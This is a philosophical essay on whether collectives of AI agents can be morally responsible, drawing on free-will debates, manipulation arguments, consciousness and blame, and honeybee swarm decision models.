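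If the sceptics are right, neither the nurse nor an AI collective can deserve blame, but we could still act to prevent either from doing harm. Sapolsky would restrain dangerous people for the same reason we take a car with bad brakes off the road, and we could shut down or retrain a dangerous collective for that reason too.

### Choices at the level of the agent

List's reply starts from what people mean by "possible". When a forecaster says that it may or may not rain tomorrow, she means that the state of the weather, as meteorologists describe it, allows either outcome. She is not making a claim about every molecule of air. In *Do group agents have free will?*, List argues that we should treat choices in the same way. On this view, whether the nurse could have read the label depends on whether her state as an agent allowed it. That state includes her beliefs, aims and options, but not the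 position of every ion in her brain.

Suppose that physics is deterministic, and that three slightly different physical states, s₁, s₂ and s₃, all realize the same agent-level state. In each of them the nurse is holding the vial, knows that she should check it and would rather not bother. Her decision tree might look like this:

```
holding the vial, label unread      (realized by s₁, s₂ or s₃)
 ├── reads the label                (follows from s₁ and s₂)
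 └── gives the drug unchecked       (follows from s₃)
```

Each physical state has exactly one future, but the agent-level state that s₁ and s₃ both realize has two. If f(s) is the physical state that follows s, and m(s) is the agent-level state that s realizes, then m(s₁) = m(s₃) but m(f(s₁)) ≠ m(f(s₃)). So a system can be physically deterministic and still have more than one possible future at the level of agency.

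A sceptic will answer that the nurse was in fact in s₃, and that she could have read the label only in the sense that somebody who fitted the same rough description could have read it. A spinning coin also has two futures if we describe it roughly enough, and nobody thinks the coin is free. List can reply that the coin is not an agent and has no intentions that control how it lands. That is true, but then branching explains rather little about why the nurse is free. It mainly shows that determinism does not rule out her having options. Other defenders of free will want the options to exist at the physical level too. Robert Kane, for example, has suggested that quantum events in the brain matter for some free choices.

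List also rejects the sceptics' standard for freedom, which he calls ultimate control, meaning control over an action and its entire causal history. Nobody has such control, so if freedom required it, he argues, the concept would be useless for telling free actions from unfree ones, such as a nurse's careless mistake from one caused by a seizure. This is a good reason to have a concept that separates the two cases, but a weaker reason to think the careless nurse deserves blame, since Sapolsky can also separate them by asking which nurse would do better after a reprimand.

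Some sceptics argue instead that neurons do all the causing, so decisions have no effect. They often cite the experiments that Benjamin Libet and colleagues published in 1983, in which brain activity began to build before people reported deciding to move. List gives a good answer by applying the test he uses for companies, which is whether the intention makes the difference to what happens.

Many different firing patterns could have realized the nurse's decision to skip the label, and she would have skipped it with any of them. If a few neurons had fired slightly differently, she would probably still have skipped it, but she would not have if she had decided differently. So her decision, rather than the exact firing pattern, made the difference to whether she skipped the label.

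The same reasoning applies to firms. The state of a firm considering a new market is compatible with many combinations of attitudes among its staff, and may leave open whether the firm enters. List adds that there is no good reason to think the staff are deterministic anyway, since they make choices of their own. The members of an AI collective may not be open in this way, because software usually gives the same output when its inputs and random seed are the same. The collective might then have alternatives only at the level of the whole. If that is enough for a nurse with a deterministic brain, it should be enough for a collective, provided that the collective has aims and judgements of its own, since without them it has no agent-level state that could leave anything open.

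### Acting from one's own commitments

Many philosophers think that a free action does not need alternatives. In Frankfurt's best-known example, Jones has a brain implant that will make him do something if he does not choose to do it himself. He chooses to do it, so the implant stays idle. Jones seems responsible, although he would have done the same thing either way.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built a theory around such cases in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They look at the mechanism that produced the action, which for Jones is his ordinary deliberation, and ignore the idle implant. The mechanism must respond to reasons. It must recognize reasons, including some moral ones, in an intelligible pattern, and in at least some situation a good enough reason to do otherwise would have led it to do otherwise.

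The mechanism must also be the agent's own. Fischer and Ravizza think people make their mechanisms their own as they grow up. A child learns that its choices affect the world and that others may fairly resent or thank it for them. It comes to see itself this way because the evidence supports it. If a scientist secretly replaced someone's decision-making mechanism, that person would not be responsible for what the new mechanism produced the next morning, however well it responded to reasons.

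Hess thinks that companies can be free in much this sense. In *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)*, she answers the worry that outside forces control a company, which the philosopher Ish Haji had pressed by asking whether collectives could be the ultimate originators of what they do. Her imaginary company, Acme, develops a new product line because it wants one, and that desire came out of Acme's own ways of forming and revising commitments. Even a new chief executive cannot normally replace those commitments by decree. Hess observes that new managers make changes gradually, after much negotiation over what is already in place.

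An AI collective could respond to reasons and still fail the ownership requirement. If it adapts to new reasons only because a human operator keeps rewriting its instructions, the responsiveness belongs largely to the operator. If ownership requires a history, a newly assembled collective may not have existed long enough to meet the requirement. If one of its AI agents wrote "we take responsibility" in a shared file, that would not show that the collective regards itself as a fair target of blame, any more than one employee's apology shows that a company does.

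### Aims that somebody else put there

The aims of an AI collective trace back to the people who built it, even if it runs for years without an operator. Alfred Mele's story of two philosophers, Ann and Beth, suggests why that might matter. Ann happily works twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Beth is equally talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he has brainwashers secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now loves the long hours, and if she reflects on her values, she endorses them as Ann does. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are now alike in every relevant way.

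The manipulation argument applies this verdict to machines:

1. An agent is not responsible for actions that flow from values which others engineered in it.
2. The actions of AI systems flow from values which others engineered in them.
3. So AI systems are not responsible for their actions.

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers might one day build robots with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own values. They still think that such robots might not be responsible, because of how they came to have these capacities.

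Their test is whether the agent could give up the value in question. They imagine a mercenary, the son of a tyrannical soldier, who grows uneasy about the killing, gives up nearly everything he believed and becomes a peace activist. They think a robot could not do the same. It may learn a great deal, but without an initial objective it would have no motive to do anything, including learn. Somebody else programmed that objective, and the robot cannot get rid of it. Their example is reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring what it does.

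Their case against the responsibility of human groups is different. They argue that the members are ultimately responsible, because members create a group to serve their own purposes and it can act only through their intentional actions, which remain under their control. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, extend the case to groups of humans and robots. They argue that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot carry part of the responsibility for what a mixed group does.

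The argument about human groups does not transfer well to a collective of AI agents, because if none of the members can be responsible, the responsibility cannot lie with them. Someone who wants to excuse the collective therefore has to argue from the fact that it was engineered, and perhaps blame its makers.

### Courtenage on human members

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, also compares design to manipulation, but excuses only the machines. He distinguishes limiting what someone can do from tampering with how they choose. Suppose X wants Z to suffer and will secretly stop Y from sparing Z. Y can still be to blame for ruining Z's reputation if Y really wanted to ruin it. But if X plants that wish in Y's mind, so that Y cannot even conceive of sparing Z, Y is not to blame.

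Courtenage argues that design excuses a machine from responsibility because it both limits the machine's options and supplies the beliefs and desires with which the machine chooses among them. Founders also design companies for a purpose, but a company consists of people whose wills its founders did not design. Its directors may come to care about the environment for their own reasons and rewrite its policies. Courtenage thinks that manipulation excuses only when it is total, so partly free companies remain responsible. A machine's users and developers can also change it, but they are not parts of it, so their freedom does not make the machine free.

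Courtenage considers two ways in which a machine might escape its design. It could choose at random, but then chance would determine what it does, and the instruction to choose at random would be part of the design. It could also rewrite its own code. But it would judge the changes by standards from the original design, so he thinks the manipulation would carry over into each new version.

A collective made up only of AI agents has no human members who could make it responsible. Its agents may bring in aims that the person who assembled the collective never chose, much as employees bring in values that a founder never chose. But those aims come from another designer, the company that trained the model. On Courtenage's view, the collective would therefore be excused along with its members. He concedes, however, that a design might be so general that it leaves a machine free enough to be responsible.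 His example is a robot with the broad goal of making people happy, which has to learn from them what that involves. He does not say how general the design would have to be, so it is hard to tell whether a given AI collective would be excused.

### Nobody chose their genes or their upbringing

But persons did not make themselves either. The nurse did not choose her genes, her parents or the school that taught her how seriously to take rules. If an unchosen origin removed responsibility, nobody would be responsible.

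Hakli and Mäkelä anticipate this. They say that the kind of outside influence matters, not the mere fact of it. The soldier's son could still reject what his father taught him, but the robot cannot give up the objective it was programmed with. Their account applies even if no other agent did the shaping, as long as the agent ends up with a value that it cannot shed and did not arrange to have.

Many parents could not stop loving their children if they tried, and they did not choose to be this way. If a father lies to the police to protect his son, we may sympathize with him, but we do not usually deny that he is responsible for the lie. So either a value that a person cannot give up is no excuse for acting on it, or it excuses many people whom we ordinarily blame.

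The claim that robots are stuck with their objectives is also doubtful. A scoring rule is the trainer's standard, and a trained system need not have the rule as an aim. It may have acquired other aims that happened to score well. Whether those aims can change later, and whether the system can change them for good reasons, depends on the system. An AI collective that could revise its aims in response to moral criticism would resemble the soldier's son more than the robot in the factory.

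Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, argues that designed agents can be responsible on all the mainstream theories of responsibility. Some of these theories make such an agent harder to design than others. On a theory like Fischer and Ravizza's, for instance, the agent would presumably need a good decision-making mechanism and would also have to make that mechanism its own.

Greene and Cohen use the similarity between design and upbringing for the opposite purpose. They imagine Mr Puppet, who commits a murder during a drug deal. At his trial, a scientist testifies that he and his colleagues selected Mr Puppet's genes and scripted the important events of his life so that he would become a criminal. Mr Puppet is as rational as other criminals, but many people feel that he is not fully to blame. Greene and Cohen argue that the scientists' plot makes no real difference, because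 every criminal is the product of forces beyond his control.

So the likeness can be used to argue either that the nurse is innocent or that the collective is guilty. It shows only that being designed is not enough to tell them apart. Anyone who is more confident that the nurse is to blame than that Mr Puppet is innocent has a reason to hold some designed agents responsible. The designers can be responsible too. If the scientists planned the murder, they are murderers whether or not Mr Puppet is responsible, and the guilt of a harmful AI collective likewise does not excuse its builders.

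### A nation that imitates a brain

If asked why they could blame the nurse but not a machine, most people would probably first mention that she can feel terrible about what she did. This answer appeals to phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the thing in question. The sceptics do not discuss experience, and it plays no part in the manipulation argument.

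Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) asks whether functional organization alone could produce conscious experience. Block imagines each of China's roughly one billion citizens playing the part of one neuron for an hour. Each has a two-way radio and a simple rule for when to signal others, and together they control an artificial body. If they all follow their rules, the system has the same functional organization as a human mind. But Block finds it very doubtful that the system as a whole would feel anything. If it would not, experience requires more than the right functional organization.

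The example is close to the compositional argument, with citizens in place of AI agents, except that the citizens are conscious and responsible people. They understand nothing of what the whole is doing, though, so if the artificial body hit someone, it would be odd to blame them when they had only followed their signalling rules. The strong form implies that the whole could be to blame. Readers who find this absurd probably do so because they doubt that the whole is conscious.

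Eric Schwitzgebel warns against trusting that reaction. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), he starts from the common view that people and rabbits are conscious because of how their matter is organized. He argues that it would be prejudiced to deny consciousness to an intelligent alien only because its parts lie far apart. One of his aliens has a brain spread across detachable limbs, which communicate by light signals. The United States is also a physical thing with widely spaced parts, which exchange enormous amounts of information. It monitors itself, responds to threats and pursues goals. Schwitzgebel doubts that materialists can give a principled reason for counting the alien as conscious but not the country.

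His conclusion is conditional, so one could take it as a reason to doubt materialism, but List offers materialists a way to avoid it. In *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?* (2018), he draws on a theory that ties consciousness to integration, which is how much the parts affect one another so that the whole can't be predicted from the parts taken separately. Organizations seem to have much less integration than brains do, so List tentatively concludes that they have no experiences. List's reasoning is about organizations of people, who interact mostly by talking and writing. Whether it also applies to AI collectives depends on how they work.

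None of List's three conditions for responsibility requires experience, so he thinks companies can meet them without it. But *Zombies Incorporated* argues that a real mental state must at least be possible to experience, so companies that experience nothing have no beliefs or desires and only mimic agents. On this view, they are like the zombies of philosophy, imaginary beings that behave just like us but feel nothing.

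Part of the evidence is how we treat companies. It seems acceptable to shut down a coal company that pollutes more than its share and spreads misinformation about the climate, but not to kill a person who does equal damage. This is a strong reason to think that companies matter less than people, but a weaker reason to think that they cannot be blamed, because something could have duties to others even if others owed it little. *Zombies Incorporated* accepts that holding companies responsible can be useful, partly as a bluff. The same might be true of AI collectives, but the usefulness of the bluff would not make it appropriate to blame them.

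### Why blame might need feeling

In *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, Collins gives three reasons for thinking that only something with feelings can be blameworthy. Blame makes punishment appropriate, and punishment is supposed to make the wrongdoer suffer. Blame is also meant to produce remorse, which is a feeling. And we forgive people in response to sincere remorse, so an agent that cannot feel remorse can never be forgiven.

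She therefore adds a fourth condition, moral self-awareness, to the usual three. This is the capacity for a felt awareness that one has done, is doing or will do wrong. In her view, companies can meet this condition because their members can have the feeling for them. Her example is a university that drops in the international rankings. A lecturer who privately does not care about rankings may still feel humiliated as a member of the university, because its culture calls for it. Collins attributes this humiliation to the university. In the same way, a company is aware of its wrongdoing if a member feels, as part of her job and from the company's point of view, that "we" did wrong.

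It is debatable whether the feeling is the company's. Collins accepts that the lecturer is the only subject of experience in the story. She argues that the emotion as a whole belongs to the university because its other parts, such as the concern for rankings, come from the university. But for the purposes of blame, the feeling is what she says machines lack, and in a company only the members have it.

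In an AI collective, no member could supply the feeling unless some AI agents were conscious, and nobody knows whether any are. Even conscious agents would not help the strong form much, because an agent that could feel, from the collective's point of view, that "we" had done wrong would need a grasp of right and wrong, which would make it a fairly good candidate for responsibility itself. On Collins's view, the strong form would be more promising if the whole collective had experiences of its own, as the nurse does although her neurons presumably do not.

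Collins's reasons are not conclusive. She assumes that today's complex machines meet the usual conditions for blameworthiness and yet are not blameworthy. A defender of the strong form can deny that they meet those conditions. For example, a machine that does not really understand moral criticism fails List's first condition whether or not it feels anything. Courtenage points out that we blame and boycott companies while knowing they feel nothing. Blame often aims at remorse, but it also aims at getting the wrongdoer to admit the wrong, repair it and behave differently, which may not require feeling.

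### Semler's four capacities

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) makes the most systematic case against requiring consciousness for moral agency. She identifies four capacities that moral agency requires and asks whether something without experiences could have each one.

The first is intentional action, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport because of it, without the belief feeling like anything. Desires are a harder case because wanting something often involves a feeling, but a teacher can want a marker to write on the board without feeling any longing for it.

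Semler next considers moral concepts, such as wrongness and pain. An agent without experiences would not know what pain feels like. Semler argues that it could still know that those in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is generally bad, and how pain changes what people do. She thinks this is enough for an agent to know its obligations.

The third capacity is responsiveness to moral reasons, which Semler divides into noticing morally relevant facts, treating them as reasons and adjusting one's decisions to them. For example, if the quick way home would injure a bystander, one has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against that route and take the longer one. People often rely on feelings to do this, but feelings such as fear and self-interest also mislead them, and Semler sees no step that requires feelings.

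Moral understanding is the most difficult of the four. Semler uses Alison Hills's account, on which understanding why something is wrong involves being able to follow and give explanations and to draw the right conclusions in similar cases. None of this obviously requires conscious experience. Carissa Véliz objects that one needs at least some acquaintance with pleasure and pain to grasp why harming others matters. Semler replies that people understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although they cannot imagine what being an octopus is like. But people know what their own pain is like, and Véliz's point is that this helps them begin to understand why harming others matters. Semler acknowledges that nothing yet has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that such understanding is possible remains partly speculative.

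Semler's last example is a zombie that has harmed someone. It can explain why this was wrong, and it offers the victim compensation. She asks why its lack of feeling should stop us from holding it responsible. Her opponents then have to say what is missing, but the example will not persuade those who think that blame is essentially a demand for remorse. She acknowledges that it will not convince people who build emotions into their theory of responsibility.

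Semler also explains why companies cannot settle whether moral agency requires consciousness. A company may have no experiences of its own, but it contains people who do, and one could argue that their consciousness makes the company a moral agent. Hess (2018), in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?*, argues that companies can meet even demanding Kantian standards without being conscious, partly by drawing on information that comes from empathy, which is presumably the staff's. An AI collective may contain no consciousness at all, though it could learn about suffering from what people have written or by asking them. Semler's argument allows for such a case, but companies provide no examples of it.

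### Which rivals leave the weak form standing

Scepticism about free will, if true, defeats both forms of the compositional argument, because it leaves no responsible persons to serve as counterexamples to the part requirement. The other rival views defeat only the strong form, because their supporters can still hold that the nurse is responsible and her neurons are not. This applies to someone who thinks responsibility requires a history free of manipulation or the capacity to feel remorse, and to someone who follows Kane and thinks persons have a physical openness that software lacks.

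How badly the strong form fails depends on which rival account of responsibility is correct. If engineered aims excuse an agent, no way of organizing AI agents will make their collective responsible while it keeps the aims its makers gave it. If responsibility requires consciousness, the strong form could be kept with one change, provided that the right organization would also make the collective conscious.

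## Insect colonies, which decide as wholes and are not blamed

On the strong form of the compositional argument, persons are responsible because of how their neurons are organized. Insect colonies help show what kind of organization that would have to be. No bee or ant is responsible for anything, yet a colony can compare several options and settle on one. A honeybee swarm looking for a home does this in much the same way as some groups of neurons in a brain, but nobody seriously thinks the swarm is to blame if it moves into someone's chimney.

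### How a swarm chooses a home

When a hive becomes overcrowded in spring, the queen leaves with several thousand workers. They cluster near the old hive for a few days while several hundred of the oldest bees, the scouts, look for a new home. The zoologist Martin Lindauer worked out how the scouts report what they find. As Seeley, Visscher and Passino recount in *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms*, he noticed bees performing waggle dances on the surface of a swarm outside his institute. Foragers dance like this in the hive to advertise flowers, but these bees, which carried no nectar or pollen, were advertising places to live.

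A scout who finds a hollow tree checks, among other things, the size of the cavity, the size of the entrance and its height above the ground. She then returns to the swarm and dances. The angle and length of her waggling runs indicate where the tree is, and she dances more for a better site. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the tree, and may come back and dance for it too. Good sites therefore gain supporters faster than poor ones. Scouts also lose interest in a site after a while, and sooner if the site is poor.

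Scouts can also reduce the dancing for rival sites. A scout who has visited one site will sometimes butt a bee who is dancing for another while making a short vibration, known as a stop signal. One signal rarely has much effect, but after several the dancer usually stops dancing.

The swarm decides once enough scouts are at one site together, whether or not all the dancers agree. Around ten to fifteen scouts make a quorum. Scouts then return to the cluster and make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles, and the whole swarm takes off. A scout can play her part after seeing only one site, and most of the bees have seen none.

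### Two equally good sites

Reina, Marshall and colleagues (2016), in *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees*, describe the process with an equation for each site. Suppose that there are two equally good sites, A and B. Let a and b be the shares of scouts committed to each, and u the share committed to neither, so that a + b + u = 1. Then a changes over time as follows:

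da/dt = γu − αa + ρua − βab

The four terms correspond to what the scouts do:

- Discovery (γu): uncommitted scouts find site A by themselves.
- Abandonment (αa): scouts committed to A lose interest.
- Recruitment (ρua): dancers for A win over uncommitted scouts, so this term depends on how many there are of both.
- Cross-inhibition (βab): scouts from B give stop signals to scouts from A, who become uncommitted again.

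The equation for b is the same with a and b swapped. With more than two sites, the last term adds up the stop signals from all the rival groups.

Now set γ = 5, ρ = 5 and α = 0.2, and compare a swarm without stop signals (β = 0) to one with plenty of them (β = 5). The shares eventually settle at these values:

| | One site | The other site | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without stop signals | 49% | 49% | 1% |
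| With stop signals | 92% | 4% | 4% |

Without stop signals, the swarm gets stuck, although either site would do. With them, it picks one, and chance decides which.

It is not obvious why stop signals help, since the two groups inhibit each other equally. Subtracting the equation for b from the one for a gives the rate at which a lead grows or shrinks:

d(a − b)/dt = (ρu − α)(a − b)

The stop signals have dropped out because the term βab removes the same number of scouts from both groups. They affect the lead only by changing u, the fraction of scouts who are uncommitted. Each scout who stops dancing becomes available for recruitment, and the larger group has more dancers to recruit her. Without stop signals, hardly any scouts are available, so ρu is about 0.07, which is less than α, and any lead shrinks. With stop signals, about 14% of scouts are uncommitted when the two groups are level,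 so ρu is about 0.7, which is more than α, and even the slightest lead grows. The lead stops growing once only 4% are uncommitted, because ρu then equals α.

With these rates, the swarm breaks the deadlock only if β exceeds about 0.87. The threshold also depends on how good the sites are, as Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013) show in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*. If v is the quality of both sites, and scouts discover and recruit at rate v and abandon at rate 1/v, the threshold is

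β* = 4v³ / (v² − 1)²

The two good sites in the example above had v = 5. For two poor sites with v = 2, the threshold for β rises to about 3.6, so a swarm with β = 2 would choose between the good sites but not between the poor ones. With the poor sites, it would settle with 41% of scouts committed to each and 19% uncommitted, and the uncommitted scouts could look for a better site.

In a simulation by Pais and colleagues, a swarm stuck between two poor sites chose a better one when it later became available. If nothing better turned up, the bees could increase their stop signalling until they settled for a poor site, which would make sense because they live on the honey they brought with them. This is a suggestion, and nobody had observed a swarm doing it.

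The mechanism does not depend on anything specific to bees. In *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees*, Gray, Franci and colleagues (2017) designed a network of simple artificial agents that breaks deadlocks in a similar way. They added a rule that changes how much weight the agents give one another's opinions, and proved that it leads the network to a unanimous decision.

### Pink and yellow scouts

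A team led by the biologist Thomas Seeley (2011) found that real scouts inhibit their rivals. If they did not, the equation would be of little interest. Biologists already knew that foragers use stop signals to stop dances for dangerous feeding places, but not that scouts use them when looking for a home.

The team first recorded dancing scouts on several swarms. In close-up recordings of 40 dancers, 23 received a total of 109 stop signals, and they stopped dancing on average 36 seconds after the signals began. The signals might not have caused them to stop, because both signals and endings could become more likely as a dance goes on. So the team recorded another 109 dances, which attracted 525 signals. If the signals had no effect, many should have come midway through the long dances. Instead, they were concentrated near the end even in those dances, which suggests that they caused the bees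 to stop.

To find out which bees were stopping which, the team took two swarms, one after the other, to an island with no natural nest cavities and gave each a choice of two identical boxes. They marked scouts at one box with pink paint and scouts at the other with yellow. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and 24 from scouts of their own.

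Once a swarm had chosen, this pattern disappeared. Dancers then received 185 signals from the other colour and 210 from their own, about what would be expected if the scouts were stopping everybody. Stopping all the dances probably helps ensure that the scouts are back at the cluster when it takes off. In two more trials, the swarms had only one box and therefore no rival group. In those trials, 26% of dancers received a stop signal before the decision, compared with 66% when there were two boxes.

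The paint marks give good evidence of who inhibits whom, though only two swarms had a choice of boxes. The claim that this inhibition prevents deadlock comes from the model, since nobody took the stop signals away from a real swarm to see if it would get stuck. The model is also simplified. Miguel (2024), in *Non-linear inhibitory responses enhance performance in collective decision-making*, notes that such models usually make inhibition rise in proportion to the number of bees sending signals. Real dancers may instead keep dancing until the signals pass some threshold.

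### Scouts and neurons

Suppose a monkey has learned to look left if dots on a screen are drifting left, and right if they are drifting right. While it watches, some neurons build up activity in favour of left and others in favour of right. The monkey looks left or right depending on which group reaches a threshold first. Marius Usher and James McClelland proposed an influential model of such choices in 2001. If p is the activity for left and q the activity for right, then, leaving out random noise,

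dp/dt = I − kp − wq

Here I is the incoming evidence for left, k is the rate at which activity leaks away, and w is how strongly the neurons for right inhibit those for left. The leak corresponds to scouts losing interest, the inhibition to stop signals, and the threshold to the quorum. The equations are not quite the same, since the bees' inhibition depends on the size of both groups and both sites draw scouts from the same limited pool. But in both systems, groups of simple units accumulate evidence for different options and inhibit each other until one wins.

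*On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies* (Marshall et al., 2009) was an early attempt to make the comparison mathematically. Raising the threshold for a decision makes a brain or colony slower but more accurate. With certain settings, simple models of the brain take the least possible time for a given error rate, and the paper showed that a colony might do so as well.

In their model, scouts converted supporters of the other site directly, without making them uncommitted first. Seeley's team found that this model deadlocks between equally good sites if scouts lose interest at even a very low rate. Pais and colleagues reported evidence that their own model, which includes stop signals, is not optimal for the settings they considered. So the evidence that swarms and brains have similar mechanisms is stronger than the evidence that swarms decide optimally.

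Colonies might even share some quirks of human perception. Reina, Bose and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, simulated swarms using the same kind of equation and compared them with three laws that psychologists have found in people:

- Weber's law: the smallest difference that one can reliably detect is a fixed fraction of the size of the things compared. If a swarm could only just tell a site of quality 10 from one of quality 11, it could tell 20 from 22, but not 20 from 21.
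- Piéron's law: people react faster to stronger stimuli. The simulated swarms chose faster between good sites than between poor ones.
- The Hick–Hyman law: choosing takes longer when there are more options. This was true of the simulated swarms too, although their decision time grew exponentially with the number of sites, while in the classic human experiments it grows only with the logarithm of the number of options.

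These are only predictions about real colonies. The only earlier test Reina and colleagues knew of, with rock ants, did not find Weber's law.

Individual insects can also resemble neurons, which either fire or do not and so cannot signal how good an option is. Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, explain how such units can still find the best option together. If each has a different threshold for responding "yes", a better option exceeds more thresholds and gets more votes. They found that colonies of the ant *Myrmica kotokui* preferred the better of two options, and that the workers' thresholds varied.

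But *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* reports growing evidence that a single *Temnothorax* ant can compare nest sites by itself. If anything, this makes the colony a better test, because its members are more capable than neurons and the colony is still not responsible.

These similarities give us little reason to blame a colony, because the brain processes that most resemble a swarm's also occur in creatures we do not blame. Much of the evidence about accumulating neurons comes from monkeys deciding where to look, and we do not hold monkeys morally responsible for where they look. Reina and colleagues mention that even slime moulds, which have no brain, seem to obey Weber's law.

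### Ants that walk in a circle

The naturalist William Beebe described a less impressive case of ants acting together in *Edge of the Jungle* (1921). In British Guiana he found a column of army ants marching in a closed loop some 1,200 feet around. An ant took about two and a half hours to complete a lap. The march lasted around two days, by which time many of the ants had died.

Army ants are nearly blind and find their way mostly by scent. Each follows the trail of the ants in front and adds to it as she walks, which normally keeps a raiding column together. But if some ants lose contact with the rest, and the ants leading this group come across the trail of those at its back, they follow it and the group walks in a loop. Each lap makes the scent stronger, although every ant is doing what usually works.

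People also persist in hopeless plans, so this failure alone does not show what colonies lack. But a hiker who passes the same fallen tree for the third time can realize that she is going in circles and should stop following the path. The ants' trail records where they have walked, but they cannot use it, individually or together, to notice that they are getting nowhere.

This one disaster is not a fair basis for judging all colonies. A honeybee swarm can drop a site that had strong early support if scouts find a much better one in time. This lets the swarm correct mistakes, but only about which site is best. A colony that never got stuck would make better decisions, but it would still be no more blameworthy than a cat.

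### Avoiding harm without judging it wrong

A swarm meets some of the usual conditions for responsibility rather well. Its scouts gather information relevant to its choice. It also has alternatives in List's sense, since a swarm evenly split between two good sites can choose either. But it clearly lacks moral agency, because it cannot judge its options by moral standards.

Suppose the best cavity in the area is in the wall of a house, and a child who lives there is dangerously allergic to bee stings. The scouts measure the cavity and its entrance, but not the danger to the child. If the swarm moves in, it is not disregarding that danger, as a careless builder might.

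Suppose evolution had given scouts an aversion to the smell of humans. The quality v of the house would go down, scouts would dance less for it, and the swarm would probably go somewhere else. The child would be safer, but the swarm would be avoiding the house for the same kind of reason that it avoids a damp tree. If somebody wrapped the wall in plastic to block the scent, the swarm would move in, even though the danger to the child was just as great.

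So adding one more thing to measure does not give the swarm a moral standard. To judge that moving in would be wrong, it would have to connect the danger to the child with other harms, including those that have no smell, and be able to tell when a harm is serious enough to outweigh a good home. There may be no sharp point at which sensitivity to harm becomes an understanding of why harm matters, but a swarm is far from understanding that.

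### Remembering past decisions

People can look back on what they did and wish they had done otherwise. The equation for the swarm doesn't represent anything like this. It predicts what happens next from the present values of a, b and u, regardless of how the swarm reached them. A swarm that has just abandoned an early favourite is in the same state as one that never had a favourite, if those three values are now the same.

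Experience changes real colonies. Scouts remember where sites are, and in experiments published in 2004, Elizabeth Langridge, Nigel Franks and Ana Sendova-Franks found that rock ant colonies became faster at moving nests when made to do it repeatedly. But a colony can get better at moving without representing any earlier move as its own decision, just as your legs can get stronger without a record of where they have walked.

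Memory is also not enough for responsibility. A chess program can store all its games and use them to avoid old mistakes without being to blame for any of its moves. And responsibility may not always require a memory of past decisions. If a man who forms no lasting memories sees that a stranger is in his way and shoves her down the stairs, he may well be to blame at the time he does it.

The next day, though, he cannot explain himself, and an apology would mean little if he could not connect it with anything he had done. Being able to represent one's past decisions seems to matter mainly because it lets one answer for them later.

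### Taking termites to court

People have occasionally held insects responsible for what they did. E. P. Evans, in *The Criminal Prosecution and Capital Punishment of Animals* (1906), describes a case from early eighteenth-century Brazil, where Franciscan friars took a colony of termites to a church court for eating their food and undermining their monastery. The court gave the termites a lawyer, who argued that they had been there first and were more industrious than the friars. It ordered the friars to provide other land and the termites to move there. A friar read the order aloud at the termite mounds, and according to a chronicle, the termites then marched off in columns.

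Even if we believe the part about the columns, the termites cannot have left because they accepted the ruling. People can move termites with poison or by taking away their food, but not by telling them that the food belongs to someone else, so in Pettit's terms the colony, like a cow, is not conversable.

Pettit distinguishes personal agents from agents that are not persons. A swarm plausibly passes his test for simple agency, because it keeps pursuing a good home whether there are two sites or five, and whether they are trees or boxes. Many animals pass it too. A personal agent can also speak for itself and let other people hold it to what it says. Pettit therefore devotes part of his account of human groups to how a group comes to speak for itself. Its members have to authorize somebody to speak for it, keep what it says consistent, and be able to make commitments on its behalf.

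In *The Birth of Ethics* (2018), Pettit explains such commitments by the excuses a speaker gives up. If you avow a belief, you can no longer explain a mistake by saying that you misread your own mind. If you pledge to do something, you also give up the excuse that you changed your mind. Suppose the owners of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* had promised the port that no ferry would leave before somebody had checked its doors. They could not then have excused leaving with the doors open by saying that they had changed their minds. A termite colony has no such excuses to give up, because it has never told anyone what it believes or will do.

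Scouts in a swarm interrupt each other all the time, but this is not criticism of the swarm. A stop signal gives no reason for stopping. The scouts from the pink box and the yellow box inhibited each other although the boxes were identical. More importantly, the signals go from one bee to another and none is addressed to the swarm, just as neurons in a person's brain inhibit one another without anyone criticizing the person.

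Being conversable takes more than producing the right words. A parrot that says "sorry" has not accepted a complaint. To respond to the complaint that it broke a promise, an agent has to connect the complaint with something it did, see why breaking the promise mattered, and be able to act differently as a result. Conversability therefore requires the other two things that a swarm lacks, some representation of what the agent has done and some grasp of the standard by which others are judging it.

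### Hofstadter's talking colony

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter imagined Aunt Hillary, an ant colony that one can reason with. Her friend, an anteater, talks to her by drawing trails in the ground, and she replies by changing the trails that her ants make. No ant understands the conversation. When the anteater arrives, the ants panic, but the colony is pleased to see him. He eats some of the ants, but he describes himself as a kind of surgeon who keeps the colony healthy.

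Suppose Aunt Hillary promises the anteater that she will leave a neighbour's picnic alone, and then sends her ants to strip it because she thinks nobody will find out. It would make sense for the anteater to be angry with her, since she knew what she had promised and could have kept her word, but not with any of the ants. If such a colony could exist, it would be the responsible group that the strong form needs, one whose members are not responsible for anything.

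In Hofstadter's story, Aunt Hillary's ants once belonged to a different colony, Johant Sebastiant Fermant, who had a great talent for mathematics. A flood scattered the ants and destroyed the colony's organization. The survivors later regrouped as Aunt Hillary, who has a different personality and little interest in mathematics. If Fermant had broken a promise before the flood, it would be odd to blame Aunt Hillary for it, though she consists of the same ants. This suggests that responsibility follows the organization and not the members.

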